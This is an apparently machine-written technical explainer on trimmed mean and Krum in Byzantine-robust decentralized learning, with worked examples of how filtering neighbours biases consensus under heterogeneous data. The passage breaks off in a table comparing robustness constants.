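# Trimmed mean and Krum in Byzantine-robust decentralized learning: how filtering neighbours biases the consensus

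## Averaging models over a network with untrusted participants

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on data spread across many machines, without a central server. Each machine, or node, keeps its own copy of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), improves that copy on its own data, and averages it with the copies of the nodes it is directly linked to. Nodes share only their parameters and keep their data local. After enough rounds, the copies should be nearly identical and should reflect the data of the whole network.

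In the more familiar arrangement, a server collects an update from every worker, averages the updates and sends the result back. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017) point out in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* that such a server can run short of bandwidth as the network grows, and that the whole system fails if the server does. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, call the server version "distributed" and the serverless version "decentralized", but note that other authors swap the two words or treat them as synonyms.

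Plain averaging uses every message a node receives, including false parameters from a broken or hostile node. A common remedy is for each node to compare the messages it receives and discard some. Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values, and Krum keeps a single message that is close to most of the others. Both also discard honest messages, so the nodes can converge to a point other than the average of the honest nodes' parameters, or fail to agree on one.

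### One round of training

The standard algorithm is decentralized stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, divide each round into computation, communication and aggregation. Say node $i$ holds the model $x_i^t$ at round $t$. It draws a small random batch of its own data and computes the gradient $g_i(x_i^t)$, the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest. Then it takes a step of size $\alpha$ the other way:

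$$x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^t - \alpha\, g_i(x_i^t).$$

It sends this half-finished model to its neighbours and receives theirs. Finally it replaces its model with a weighted average over its neighbours and itself:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j m_{ij}\, x_j^{t+1/2}.$$

The weights $m_{ij}$ form the mixing matrix $M$, which has one row per node. An entry is zero where two nodes have no link. No entry is negative and every row sums to 1, so $M$ is row stochastic and each new model is a weighted average. If every column also sums to 1, $M$ is doubly stochastic.

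Row $i$ holds the weights that node $i$ uses. Column $j$ holds the weights that node $j$'s model receives across the network, so column sums of 1 mean that every node has the same total influence. They also mean that averaging leaves the network mean where it was:

$$\sum_i x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_i \sum_j m_{ij} x_j = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i m_{ij}\Big) x_j$$
$$= \sum_j x_j \quad \text{when every column sum } \sum_i m_{ij} \text{ equals } 1.$$

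Add the gradient step back in, and the mean $\bar x$ of all $n$ models moves by

$$\bar x^{t+1} = \bar x^t - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i g_i(x_i^t).$$

This is ordinary gradient descent on the average of all the nodes' losses, except that each node evaluates its gradient at its own slightly different model. If the column sums are unequal, training gives some nodes' data more weight than others'.

### Getting the weights right with local information

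Three nodes in a line, P–Q–R, might each hold a single number instead of a whole model. If P has 0, Q has 6 and R has 3, the mean is 3. The most natural rule is for each node to give equal weight to itself and its neighbours. P then moves to 3, Q to 3 and R to 4.5, which raises the mean to 3.5 because Q's number entered all three averages, while P's and R's entered only two each. If the nodes keep applying this rule, they eventually agree on 24/7, about 3.43, instead of 3, even though no node lied or filtered anything.

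Metropolis-Hastings weights repair this. Write $d_i$ for the degree of node $i$, meaning its number of neighbours. In the form that He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, use, two neighbours give each other the weight

$$m_{ij} = \frac{1}{\max(d_i, d_j) + 1},$$

and each node keeps whatever is left of its total of 1 for itself. The formula is symmetric in $i$ and $j$, so each column contains the same numbers as the matching row and must have the same sum. For the line, P and R have degree 1 and Q has degree 2, which gives

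$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

One round of averaging changes the nodes' values from 0, 6 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4. The mean is still 3, and further rounds bring all three nodes to it.

Nodes can compute these weights without knowing the whole network. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025), a paper on teams of learning agents, describes a setup with two rounds of communication, in which nodes first find their neighbours and then send them their own degrees. A hostile node can misreport its degree, but it gains little. As He and colleagues observe, its best option is to report a small number, and the formula caps its weight at node $i$ at $1/(d_i+1)$ whatever it reports.

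### How quickly the copies come together

The shape of the network decides how many rounds this takes, and the Laplacian matrix $L$ captures the relevant part of the shape. Its diagonal holds the degrees, with $-1$ wherever two nodes have a link and 0 elsewhere. (With weighted links, the weights replace the ones.) For P–Q–R,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

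Multiplying $L$ by the nodes' values gives, at each node, the sum of its differences from its neighbours. These sums are all zero when the nodes agree, so 0 is always an eigenvalue of $L$ (a factor by which the matrix scales a particular pattern of values). Here the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The second-smallest, $\mu_2 = 1$, is called the algebraic connectivity. It is zero if the network splits into disconnected parts, and small if only a few links join two halves.

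On this line the Metropolis-Hastings matrix $M$ happens to equal $I - L/3$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $L$ is the graph Laplacian. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) lists the identity minus a small multiple of the Laplacian as the other usual way to build doubly stochastic weights. The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1, 2/3 and 0. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the mean, which stays the same, and 2/3 to the disagreement that is slowest to decay, with P low and R high by the same amount. This disagreement shrinks by a third every round, so nodes that start at 2, 3 and 4 move to 2.33, 3 and 3.67 after one round.

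That third is the spectral gap $\gamma$. He and colleagues define $\gamma$ so that one round of averaging multiplies the distance from the mean by at most $1-\gamma$. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) instead defines it as $\mu_2$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. Both definitions give 1/3 on this line, but they do not always match, so values of $\gamma$ from different papers are not strictly comparable.

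Adding a link between P and R turns the line into a triangle, with Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3. The gap is now 1, and every node reaches the exact average in a single round. For larger sparse networks, He and colleagues report much smaller gaps of 0.131 for nine honest nodes on a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around), 0.084 for a random "small-world" network of ten, and 0.043 for a dumbbell, which is two fully connected groups with one link between them. In another of their dumbbells, one extra random link between the groups nearly doubled the gap, from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Nedić and colleagues show that, for a slightly slower variant of the Metropolis weights on a line, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. On a complete network, it does not grow with the number of nodes.

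### What a Byzantine node can do

A Byzantine node may send anything, whether it is malfunctioning or under hostile control. Yang and colleagues trace the term to a 1982 problem in which generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors, must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. The original result was that no method works unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. The Byzantine model allows much worse faults than the "crash" model, in which a faulty node goes silent.

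The learning literature mostly assumes worst-case attackers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Krum, assumes that attackers can collude and know the whole system, including the aggregation rule and every honest message. Without a server, they can also send each neighbour a different message in the same round. Recent work keeps this assumption. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), nodes pull models from a few random peers each round, and the guarantees cover these same attackers. In He and colleagues' model, however, attackers cannot alter an honest node's memory or tamper with messages between two honest nodes. *FedSharp* (2026), on learning over noisy channels, also rules out forged identities, since a node could otherwise invent enough fake neighbours to outvote the honest ones. In one of its two attacks,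 hostile nodes behave honestly for the first 20 rounds, so past good behaviour is weak evidence that a node is honest.

Plain averaging has no defence against any of this. Suppose a Byzantine node Z is attached to P in the line above, with the starting values 0, 6 and 3. P now has two neighbours, Q and Z, and the Metropolis-Hastings rule gives weight 1/3 to each of P, Q and Z. Z can make P's next value 100 by sending 294, because $(0 + 6 + 294)/3 = 100$. It can reach any other target $u$ by subtracting the weighted honest values from $u$ and dividing the result by its own weight. Giving Z a smaller weight only means that it has to send a more extreme value. Blanchard and colleagues proved that every weighted sum is vulnerable in this way in the server setting.

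The damage also spreads to Q, which has no Byzantine neighbour and holds about 35.7 one round later. If Z keeps adjusting its message to hold P at 100, Q and R drift up to 100 too. By then Z is also sending 100, so its messages look the same as the others.

A message of 294 next to a 0 and a 6 is easy to spot, and filtering rules are designed to discard it. Yang and colleagues say the same about the equivalent attack on a server, and point to subtler strategies. A careful attacker would stay closer to the honest values and push the average a little every round.

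The number of Byzantine nodes is a poor measure of the danger, because each one can treat each of its links separately. A better measure is the Byzantine weight $b$, the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest node, which here is 1/3, at P. One attacker with heavy links to every honest node can do more harm than many attackers at the edge of the network. For the same reason, connectivity should be measured among the honest nodes alone. He et al. do this by removing the Byzantine nodes from the analysis and returning their weight to the honest nodes they were attached to. If the original weights were symmetric between honest nodes, the resulting matrix is doubly stochastic. In the example, it is the matrix $M$ above. It describes the averaging that honest nodes would do if they knew which neighbours to ignore.

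### Honest nodes that look like attackers

If all honest nodes drew their data from the same source, their models would cluster, and anything far from the cluster would be suspect. Blanchard and colleagues assumed this. Real networks rarely oblige: a hospital that treats mostly children will have different records from its neighbours, and its gradients will pull its model elsewhere. This is heterogeneity, and a common way to measure it is the smallest $G^2$ for which

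$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \big\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\big\|^2 \le G^2$$

at every model $x$. Here $h$ is the number of honest nodes, $f_i$ is node $i$'s loss over all its data and $f$ is the average of these losses. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, add a term that grows with the gradient of $f$, because the simple bound fails even for least-squares regression. Heterogeneity is separate from the noise that comes from using small random batches, although both spread honest messages apart.

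Suppose a node receives the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0. The 5.0 may come from an attacker or from the children's hospital, and a rule that only compares the messages of one round cannot distinguish the two cases. If it discards the 5.0, it may lose information that the other neighbours lack.

He et al. showed that filtering neighbours' models can fail badly even when there is no attacker. They trained a digit classifier on a dumbbell network, in which a bridge joins two groups of nodes. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had images of 5 to 9. The node at the bridge received only one model from the other group, and that model was both unusual and outnumbered. Trimmed mean and two other robust rules discarded the other group's models, and accuracy stalled at about 50%. When both groups had the same mix of digits, the data within one group were enough for good accuracy.

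Ruan and colleagues analysed robust SGD with a server and found that local momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its gradients, eliminates the lasting error due to batch noise but not the error due to heterogeneity. They proved a matching lower bound on the remaining error for the algorithms they studied. There is little reason to expect this error to be easier to remove without a server.

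### Resisting, agreeing, and agreeing on the average

The word "robust" covers three goals for a network, which can meet some of them without meeting the others. One is to resist false messages, so that attackers cannot move honest models wherever they like. A node that ignores all its neighbours achieves this goal perfectly but learns nothing from them.

Another goal is agreement, or consensus, which means that all honest nodes end with the same model. The usual measure is the disagreement, the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean. In the line P–Q–R, it starts at 6 and falls to 2/3 after one Metropolis-Hastings round. Agreement alone does not show that the shared model is good, since Z got all three honest nodes to agree on 100.

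The most demanding goal is agreement on the honest nodes' average. *Resilient Average Consensus* defines consensus as all nodes reaching a common value $c$, and average consensus as the case where $c$ is the mean of the starting values. Nedić and colleagues show that, without attackers, row-stochastic weights lead to consensus as long as the network stays well enough connected and every node keeps some weight on its own value. Without that self-weight, two nodes could swap values forever. They also show that reaching the average requires each column of the weight matrix to sum to 1 as well.

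Under attack, exact average consensus is out of reach, so Gaucher and colleagues ask for less. A round of communication should bring honest nodes closer, on average, to the honest mean they started from. Their measure splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|x_i^{\text{new}} - \bar x\|^2 = \text{new disagreement} + \|\bar x^{\text{new}} - \bar x\|^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the honest mean before the round. The last term is the squared bias, the distance by which the mean itself has moved. The equal-weight rule on the line shows the trade even without an attacker. Its first round cuts the total from 6 to 0.75, of which 0.5 is disagreement and 0.25 is squared bias. Later rounds wipe out the disagreement, but a squared bias of about 0.18 remains however long the nodes go on averaging.

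## Filtering neighbours with trimmed mean

Trimmed mean changes only the last step of a training round, the averaging. Before averaging, a node discards the most extreme values it received, separately for each parameter. The trimming number $f$ sets how many values it discards and represents the largest number of Byzantine neighbours the node is meant to tolerate.

### One node, one round

Call each parameter of the model a coordinate, and write $d_i$ for the number of neighbours of node $i$, as before. For every coordinate $k$, node $i$ does the following:

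1. Sort the $d_i$ values that the neighbours sent for coordinate $k$.
2. Drop the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest.
3. Average the remaining $d_i - 2f$ values with the node's own value.

If $K_i(k)$ is the set of neighbours whose values survive in coordinate $k$, the result is

$$[x_i^{t+1}]_k = \frac{1}{d_i - 2f + 1}\Big([x_i^{t+1/2}]_k + \sum_{j \in K_i(k)} [x_j^{t+1/2}]_k\Big).$$

In *BRIDGE*, Yang and Bajwa (2019) use the same formula in a slightly different order. Their nodes exchange and filter models first, then subtract the gradient.

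All the surviving values get equal weight, so with $f = 0$ the formula is the equal-weight rule from the line P–Q–R, which does not preserve the mean.

In this example, node A has five neighbours, the model has two coordinates, and $f = 1$. Neighbour Z is Byzantine, but this information is not available to A.

| Sender | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (own value) | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 (dropped) | 6 (dropped) |
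| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 2 (dropped) |
| Z | 90 (dropped) | 4 |
| **New value at A** | **3.5** | **4** |

A uses E's first coordinate and Z's second, but drops E's second and Z's first. The filter trims each coordinate separately rather than accepting or rejecting whole neighbours, so in a model with thousands of parameters, it will probably drop some coordinates from most neighbours and keep others.

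The average of the honest models is (3, 4), while averaging all six models would give (17.5, 4). Trimming gets much closer, but its first coordinate is still 0.5 too high because A had to drop B's honest 1 along with Z's 90.

Z cannot push the result above 3.5. If it sends a very low number instead, A drops that number and E's 5, and ends up with 2.5. Z can therefore get any result between 2.5 and 3.5. It doesn't need an extreme message to reach 3.5, since sending 5, the same value that E sent, works as well as sending 90.

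### Why the surviving values are safe

Trimmed mean guarantees that if at most $f$ of a node's neighbours are Byzantine, every value the node keeps lies between the smallest and largest honest values it received. The proof is a counting argument that goes back to *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985). Suppose a kept value is larger than every honest value. Then a Byzantine neighbour sent it. The $f$ values that the node dropped from the top are at least as large, so Byzantine neighbours sent those too. That makes $f + 1$ Byzantine neighbours, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a kept value smaller than every honest value.

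The node's own value is also honest, so its new value is an average of numbers inside the honest range. If every honest node does this, an averaging round can't raise the largest honest value in the network or lower the smallest. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) point out in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that this holds for their own variant of the filter, whatever the shape of the network.

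A Byzantine value that survives trimming must lie between two honest values. At most $f - 1$ other Byzantine values can be among the $f$ values dropped at the top, so at least one of those dropped is honest, and the same is true at the bottom. The surviving value is therefore a weighted average of two honest ones, as Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In the example, Z's 4 in the second coordinate is halfway between E's 2 and B's 6, so A would have reached the same result by ignoring Z and giving half of Z's weight to each of E and B. This substitution makes it possible to describe trimming by a matrix over honest nodes alone.

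The safety property is more useful when the honest range is narrow. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, sensors all measure the same quantity, so their readings are close together and any value within the range is a reasonable estimate. Models trained on different data can be far apart, and then the property allows a lot of bias.

The guarantee that the result stays within the honest range also applies only to each coordinate separately. Suppose a node holds (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and its only neighbours, all honest, send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With $f = 1$, the node receives a 1 and two 0s in every coordinate, keeps a single 0, and averages it with its own 1/3. The result is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each coordinate is within the honest range, but they sum to 1/2, whereas the coordinates of each original model sum to 1. If the parameters only work in certain combinations, filtering them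 one at a time can produce a combination that no honest node would have learned on its own.

The guarantee does not cover the gradient step, which can move a node's model outside the range that the honest nodes occupied before. The step must be able to do this, because otherwise training could never find a model better than a mixture of the starting ones.

### Setting the trimming number

LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish three bounds on the number of attackers: in the whole network, in each honest node's neighbourhood, or as a fraction of each node's neighbours. Yang and Bajwa bound the number in the whole network. A bound per neighbourhood is much more permissive for the same $f$. A network of a thousand nodes could contain dozens of attackers and still satisfy $f = 1$, as long as no honest node has two of them as neighbours. If the bound is a fraction, the trimming number depends on how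 many neighbours a node has. At 10%, rounded down, a node with 23 neighbours drops two values from each end, and a node with eight drops none. Wu and colleagues let each node choose its own trimming number, as long as that number is at least the node's count of Byzantine neighbours.

All of these require only an upper bound on the number of attackers. Setting that bound too low has very different consequences from setting it too high.

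If $f$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose E is also Byzantine, and E and Z both send 90 in the first coordinate. With $f = 1$, A drops one of the two and averages 2, 4, 90 and its own 3, which gives 24.75. The remaining false value has a weight of 1/4, so the attackers can move A to any value they like by choosing what to send, as they could under plain averaging.

If $f$ is too large, the node loses honest information. It always drops $2f$ values, of which at most $f$ can be false, so it discards at least $f$ honest values even when the bound is exactly right. With no attackers, all $2f$ are honest. At $f = 2$, node A would average its own value with only one other value in each coordinate.

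*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* puts a figure on this cost for training with a server. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) bounds the distance between the trimmed mean of the workers' gradients and the true gradient, when a fraction $\beta$ is trimmed from each end and $\beta$ is at least the fraction of attackers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main part of the bound is

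$$\frac{\beta d}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

with $d$ parameters, $m$ workers and $n$ data points per worker. The first term grows with the trimmed fraction, whatever the true fraction of attackers. Doubling $\beta$ as a precaution doubles that term even if nobody attacks. The factor in front of the bound also grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches one half.

Both terms shrink as each worker gets more data, because the workers' data come from the same source and their gradients become more alike. Yang and Bajwa make the same assumption, and report that BRIDGE remains competitive when there are no attackers. This is less reassuring for a network with heterogeneous data, since more records will not make the children's hospital's data resemble its neighbours' data.

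### How many neighbours a node needs

A node must have at least $2f + 1$ neighbours for any received value to survive trimming. With exactly $2f$, the formula still works, but the node keeps only its own value.

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) proved in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* that no other rule would solve this problem if it computes a node's next value from only its current value and the latest messages, and must always stay within the range of the honest nodes' values. Suppose a node holds the value 5 and has $2f$ neighbours, $f$ of which send lower values and $f$ higher ones. Either group could be lying. If the high values are false, the highest honest value is 5, so the node must not go above it. For the same reason, it must not go below 5 if the low values are false. Since the node cannot tell which group is lying, it has to stay at 5,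 and the attackers can repeat this in every round.

Each additional attacker that a network prepares for therefore raises the minimum number of neighbours per node by two. This limits how high $f$ can be set as a precaution. A has five neighbours, so it can use at most $f = 2$. Honest nodes need at least $2f + 1$ neighbours everywhere to agree, but this does not guarantee agreement, which also depends on the wider network. Yang and Bajwa report, however, that random networks often met their condition on the whole network once every node had more than $2f$ neighbours.

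### Whether to trim the node's own value

The only value a node can know to be honest is its own. Published versions of the filter differ in how much they use this knowledge. Suppose a node holds 10, receives 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and uses $f = 1$.

Dolev and colleagues include the node's own value in the list before trimming, so the node drops 1 and its own 10 and moves to 4.25. Vaidya and colleagues trim only the received values, as BRIDGE later did, so the node drops 1 and 6, keeps its 10, and moves to 5.25.

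LeBlanc and colleagues go further with the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR) algorithm, in which a node drops at most $f$ values strictly larger than its own and at most $f$ strictly smaller. Nothing in the example is larger than 10, so the node drops only the 1 and moves to 5.4. Keeping the 6 is safe because it lies below a value known to be honest and above several others. W-MSR also works at a node with very few neighbours. With $f = 1$ and a single neighbour whose value differs from its own, a node ignores that neighbour and keeps its own value. The surviving values can have different weights, as long as each weight stays above a fixed minimum.

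A node that never trims its own value keeps correct information, but it also stays closer to where it started. This matters a good deal for a node with unusual data, because its neighbours may drop its messages round after round, and then its data are sure to influence only its own model.

### From clocks and sensors to machine learning

Trimming is much older than decentralized learning. Dolev and colleagues wanted processes to agree on a real number to within a chosen tolerance, for uses such as synchronizing clocks or steadying sensor readings. They assumed that every process could talk to every other. After trimming, their processes average only the smallest surviving value and every $f$-th one after it, which guarantees that the spread of honest values falls by a factor of at least

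$$\left\lfloor \frac{n - 2f - 1}{f} \right\rfloor + 1$$

in each round, where $n$ is the number of processes. Four processes with one traitor at least halve their spread every round, and ten processes with one traitor cut it by a factor of eight. The method needs $n > 3f$, or $n > 5f$ if there is no limit on how long messages may take. In the latter case exact agreement is impossible with even one faulty process, so settling for approximate agreement was a real gain.

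Most networks are not complete. Vaidya and colleagues extended the method to arbitrary networks, including ones where some links carry messages in only one direction, and identified exactly which ones allow agreement. Their nodes average all the values left after trimming. LeBlanc and colleagues independently found similar conditions and added the bounds per neighbourhood, as well as a separate analysis for attackers that have to send the same value to everyone, as a radio transmitter would.

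W-MSR became widely used in control engineering. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) describes a machine-checked version of its proof, which exposed imprecise quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") in the main theorem and several missing steps in the original argument. The theorem still holds after these are corrected.

In all of this work, the nodes start with fixed numbers and only have to agree, whereas learning also requires them to minimize a loss. According to Yang and colleagues, Su and Vaidya combined trimming with a gradient step for problems with a single unknown number, as did Sundaram and Gharesifard. The honest nodes then converge to a minimizer of some weighted mixture of their losses. Su and Vaidya also showed that no method can guarantee reaching the minimizer of the equal-weight average when Byzantine nodes are present. The weights matter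 when the data are heterogeneous, but they matter little when the data come from one source, because every mixture then approaches the same underlying loss as the data grow.

A model with many parameters raises two further problems. Vectors have no natural order, so there is no largest or smallest model to drop. Nodes also cannot minimize the loss over each parameter in isolation, because the best value of one usually depends on the others. ByRDiE (Byzantine-resilient decentralized coordinate descent) avoids both problems by updating one parameter at a time across the whole network. Each update then has one unknown, so nodes can use ordinary trimming. The gradient still depends on the current values of all the other parameters.

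ByRDiE is slow because one pass through a model with $d$ parameters takes $d$ network-wide steps, and every node has to compute a gradient at each step. Yang and colleagues tested it on a linear digit classifier with 7,840 parameters because the neural network they had used elsewhere, with 122,410 parameters, was too large for it.

BRIDGE removes this bottleneck by having nodes exchange whole models, trim all coordinates in parallel, and take one full gradient step. The filter treats each parameter separately, even though the gradient links them. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), Yang and colleagues report that BRIDGE's theoretical guarantees match those of ByRDiE. Wu and colleagues extended the analysis of trimming to noisy updates, in a reinforcement-learning problem where nodes estimate the long-run reward of a fixed policy.

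### Repeating the filter, and attacks on links

BRIDGE filters once for every gradient step. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm of the same name that makes this ratio adjustable. In each block of $J$ steps, nodes exchange and trim their models $J - 1$ times and then take one gradient step. With $J = 2$ and a fixed step size, RESIST is the same as BRIDGE. With $J = 4$, nodes that communicate for 90 rounds compute 30 gradients, compared with 90 in BRIDGE.

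That helps if computing gradients is the bottleneck. It does not reduce communication, since a node still receives a complete model from each neighbour in every filtering round. With ten neighbours and the 122,410-parameter network, a node receives about 1.2 million numbers per round and must sort them coordinate by coordinate. Fang and colleagues found that a larger $J$ can also improve convergence, up to a point that depends on the problem.

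Repeating the filter does not change the minimum of $2f + 1$ neighbours, because every round brings new messages, but applying several different filters to the same messages raises it. Fang and colleagues discuss a method from the REDGRAF framework that uses three filters in each iteration. On a given network, it can withstand only a third as many attacks as a single trimmed mean.

RESIST also assumes a different attacker, one that alters messages in transit between nodes that may all be honest (a man-in-the-middle attack). Tseng and Vaidya (2014), in *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures*, had already studied agreement under temporary link faults of this kind, and Fang and colleagues brought the idea to decentralized learning. In their model, $f$ limits the number of corrupted links into any one node in any one round, and the attacker may switch links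 every round. A Byzantine node is the special case in which the attacker permanently controls the links leaving one node.

The safety argument needs almost no change, because it depends only on how many false values arrive in a round, not on who produced them or whether the same links carried false values before. Suppose an attacker corrupts a different one of A's five incoming links in each of five rounds. Every link has then carried a false message, but $f = 1$ is still enough. A defence that treated each of those links as permanently corrupted would need $f = 5$ and eleven neighbours.

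Gradient steps use only local data, so an attacker on the links cannot alter them directly. Between those steps, additional filtering rounds bring the honest models closer together if the network is sufficiently connected. The models approach a weighted average whose weights depend on which values the trimming keeps. Because the filter does not preserve the true mean, Fang and colleagues measure disagreement from this weighted average in their proofs.

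## Selecting a neighbour with Krum

Krum compares whole messages and outputs one of them unchanged, whereas trimmed mean filters each parameter separately. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum for a server that collects gradients from workers.

### The rule and a five-value example

Suppose a server receives $n$ messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$, of which at most $f$ are false. Krum works as follows:

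1. For each message $x_i$, find the $n - f - 2$ other messages closest to it. Call this set $C_i$.
2. Add up the squared distances to get a score, $s(i) = \sum_{j \in C_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2$.
3. Output the message with the lowest score. If several tie, take the one whose sender has the smallest identifier.

With five messages and $f = 1$, each score uses the two nearest others. If the messages are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, the scores are:

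| Message | Two nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| **1** | **0, 2** | **1 + 1 = 2** |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 6 | 7, 2 | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| 7 | 6, 2 | 1 + 25 = 26 |

Krum returns 1, although every node is honest and the mean is 3.2. Dropping the smallest and largest values and averaging the rest would give 3. Krum does worse because a low score requires two other values close by, and 6 and 7 have only one each. With $f = 0$, each score uses three other values, and Krum returns 2, which has a score of 21 and is still 1.2 below the mean.

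Krum ignores the most distant messages when scoring because, as Blanchard and colleagues show, two colluding attackers can defeat the simpler rule of picking the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose the honest messages are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one attacker sends 100, and the other sends 18.33, which is then the mean of all seven. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, so the simpler rule picks 18.33. With $f = 2$, Krum counts only the squared distances to the three nearest others, so 18.33 scores about 707, while 1, 2 and 3 score 6 each.

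Another option is to examine every group of $n - f$ messages and keep the most compact one, but with 30 messages and $f = 10$ there are about 30 million groups. Krum computes only the distance between each pair of messages. For $d$ parameters, its computing time grows as $n^2(d + \log n)$, while trimmed mean's grows as $dn\log n$. A node that scores its own 122,410-parameter model and those of ten neighbours compares 55 pairs, which requires about 6.7 million squared differences per round.

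### What the original guarantee covers

Krum can output a false message. The guarantee is that a false message can win only if it is close to honest ones, and this requires

$$n \ge 2f + 3.$$

A winning message's score covers $n - f - 2$ others, of which at most $f$ are false, so at least $n - 2f - 2$ are honest. The condition makes that number at least one. Attackers cannot arbitrarily inflate an honest message's score. That score leaves out $f + 1$ of the other messages, at least one of them honest, so any false message it includes is no farther away than some honest one. A false winner must beat this score, which limits its distance from the honest messages.

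To turn this into a guarantee about training, Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest workers' gradients are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient $g$. The expected squared distance of each draw from $g$ is $d\sigma^2$. If

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta^2 = 2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right),$$

then Krum's expected output is within $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ of $g$, and therefore points in broadly the right direction. For $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, $\eta$ is about 4.24, so the noise $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ must stay below about 24% of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. Training is then only sure to reach a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

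The assumption of a single distribution excludes heterogeneous data. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper, lists biases in local datasets among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs and attackers. On that view, a filter that discards the children's hospital works as intended. This is reasonable if the workers are interchangeable machines in a data centre, but not if the network is meant to learn from everybody's data.

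Using whole-message distances also lets attackers shift a single parameter further than trimmed mean would allow. Suppose honest messages vary independently around their mean by about 1 in every parameter, so that the squared distance between two of them is about $2d$. If an attacker sends the mean in every parameter except one, and shifts that one by $s$, the squared distance from the false message to each honest message is only about $d + s^2$. Krum therefore ranks the false message above the honest ones for any $s$ below roughly $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 350 for the 122,410-parameter network. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report on a system called AggregaThor, describes this $\sqrt{d}$ leeway and adds a second, coordinate-wise filter to limit it. The combination needs $n \ge 4f + 3$.

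### Averaging several selections with Multi-Krum

Krum discards $n - 1$ messages even when all of them are honest. Multi-Krum selects $m$ messages and averages them, which reduces the noise. Blanchard and colleagues define a version that repeatedly runs Krum and removes the selected message, which takes $m$ times the computation. They also suggest scoring the messages once and taking the $m$ with the lowest scores, but leave the proof as an open problem. *Supplementary proofs* provides one for $m$ up to $n - f - 2$, again for gradients from a single distribution.

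The same report estimates that, without attackers, Multi-Krum's speed relative to plain averaging is on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$. With 20 workers and $f = 4$, the largest permitted $m$ is 14, which gives about 84%. Krum uses one gradient per step, which gives about 22%.

Multi-Krum helps much less with heterogeneity. In the five-value example, the largest permitted $m$ is 2. The message 1 ranks first, and 0 and 2 tie for second, so the output is 0.5 or 1.5 depending on the tie-break. Either way, 6 and 7 have no influence. A larger $m$ would eventually include them, but with $m = n$ the rule is plain averaging and offers no protection.

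### Why Krum's error does not vanish with f

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare filters without assuming that the data come from one source. They call a rule $F$ $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ messages and any group $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar x_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar x_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the group's mean. The group stands for the honest senders, whom the server cannot identify. The constant $\kappa$ therefore limits the squared error relative to the honest messages' own spread. Allouah and colleagues prove that the two filters satisfy the definition with

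$$\kappa_{\text{trimmed mean}} = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right), \qquad \kappa_{\text{Krum}} = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

and that no rule can have a constant below $f/(n-2f)$. For 20 messages, this gives:

| $f$ | Trimmed mean | Krum | Lower limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
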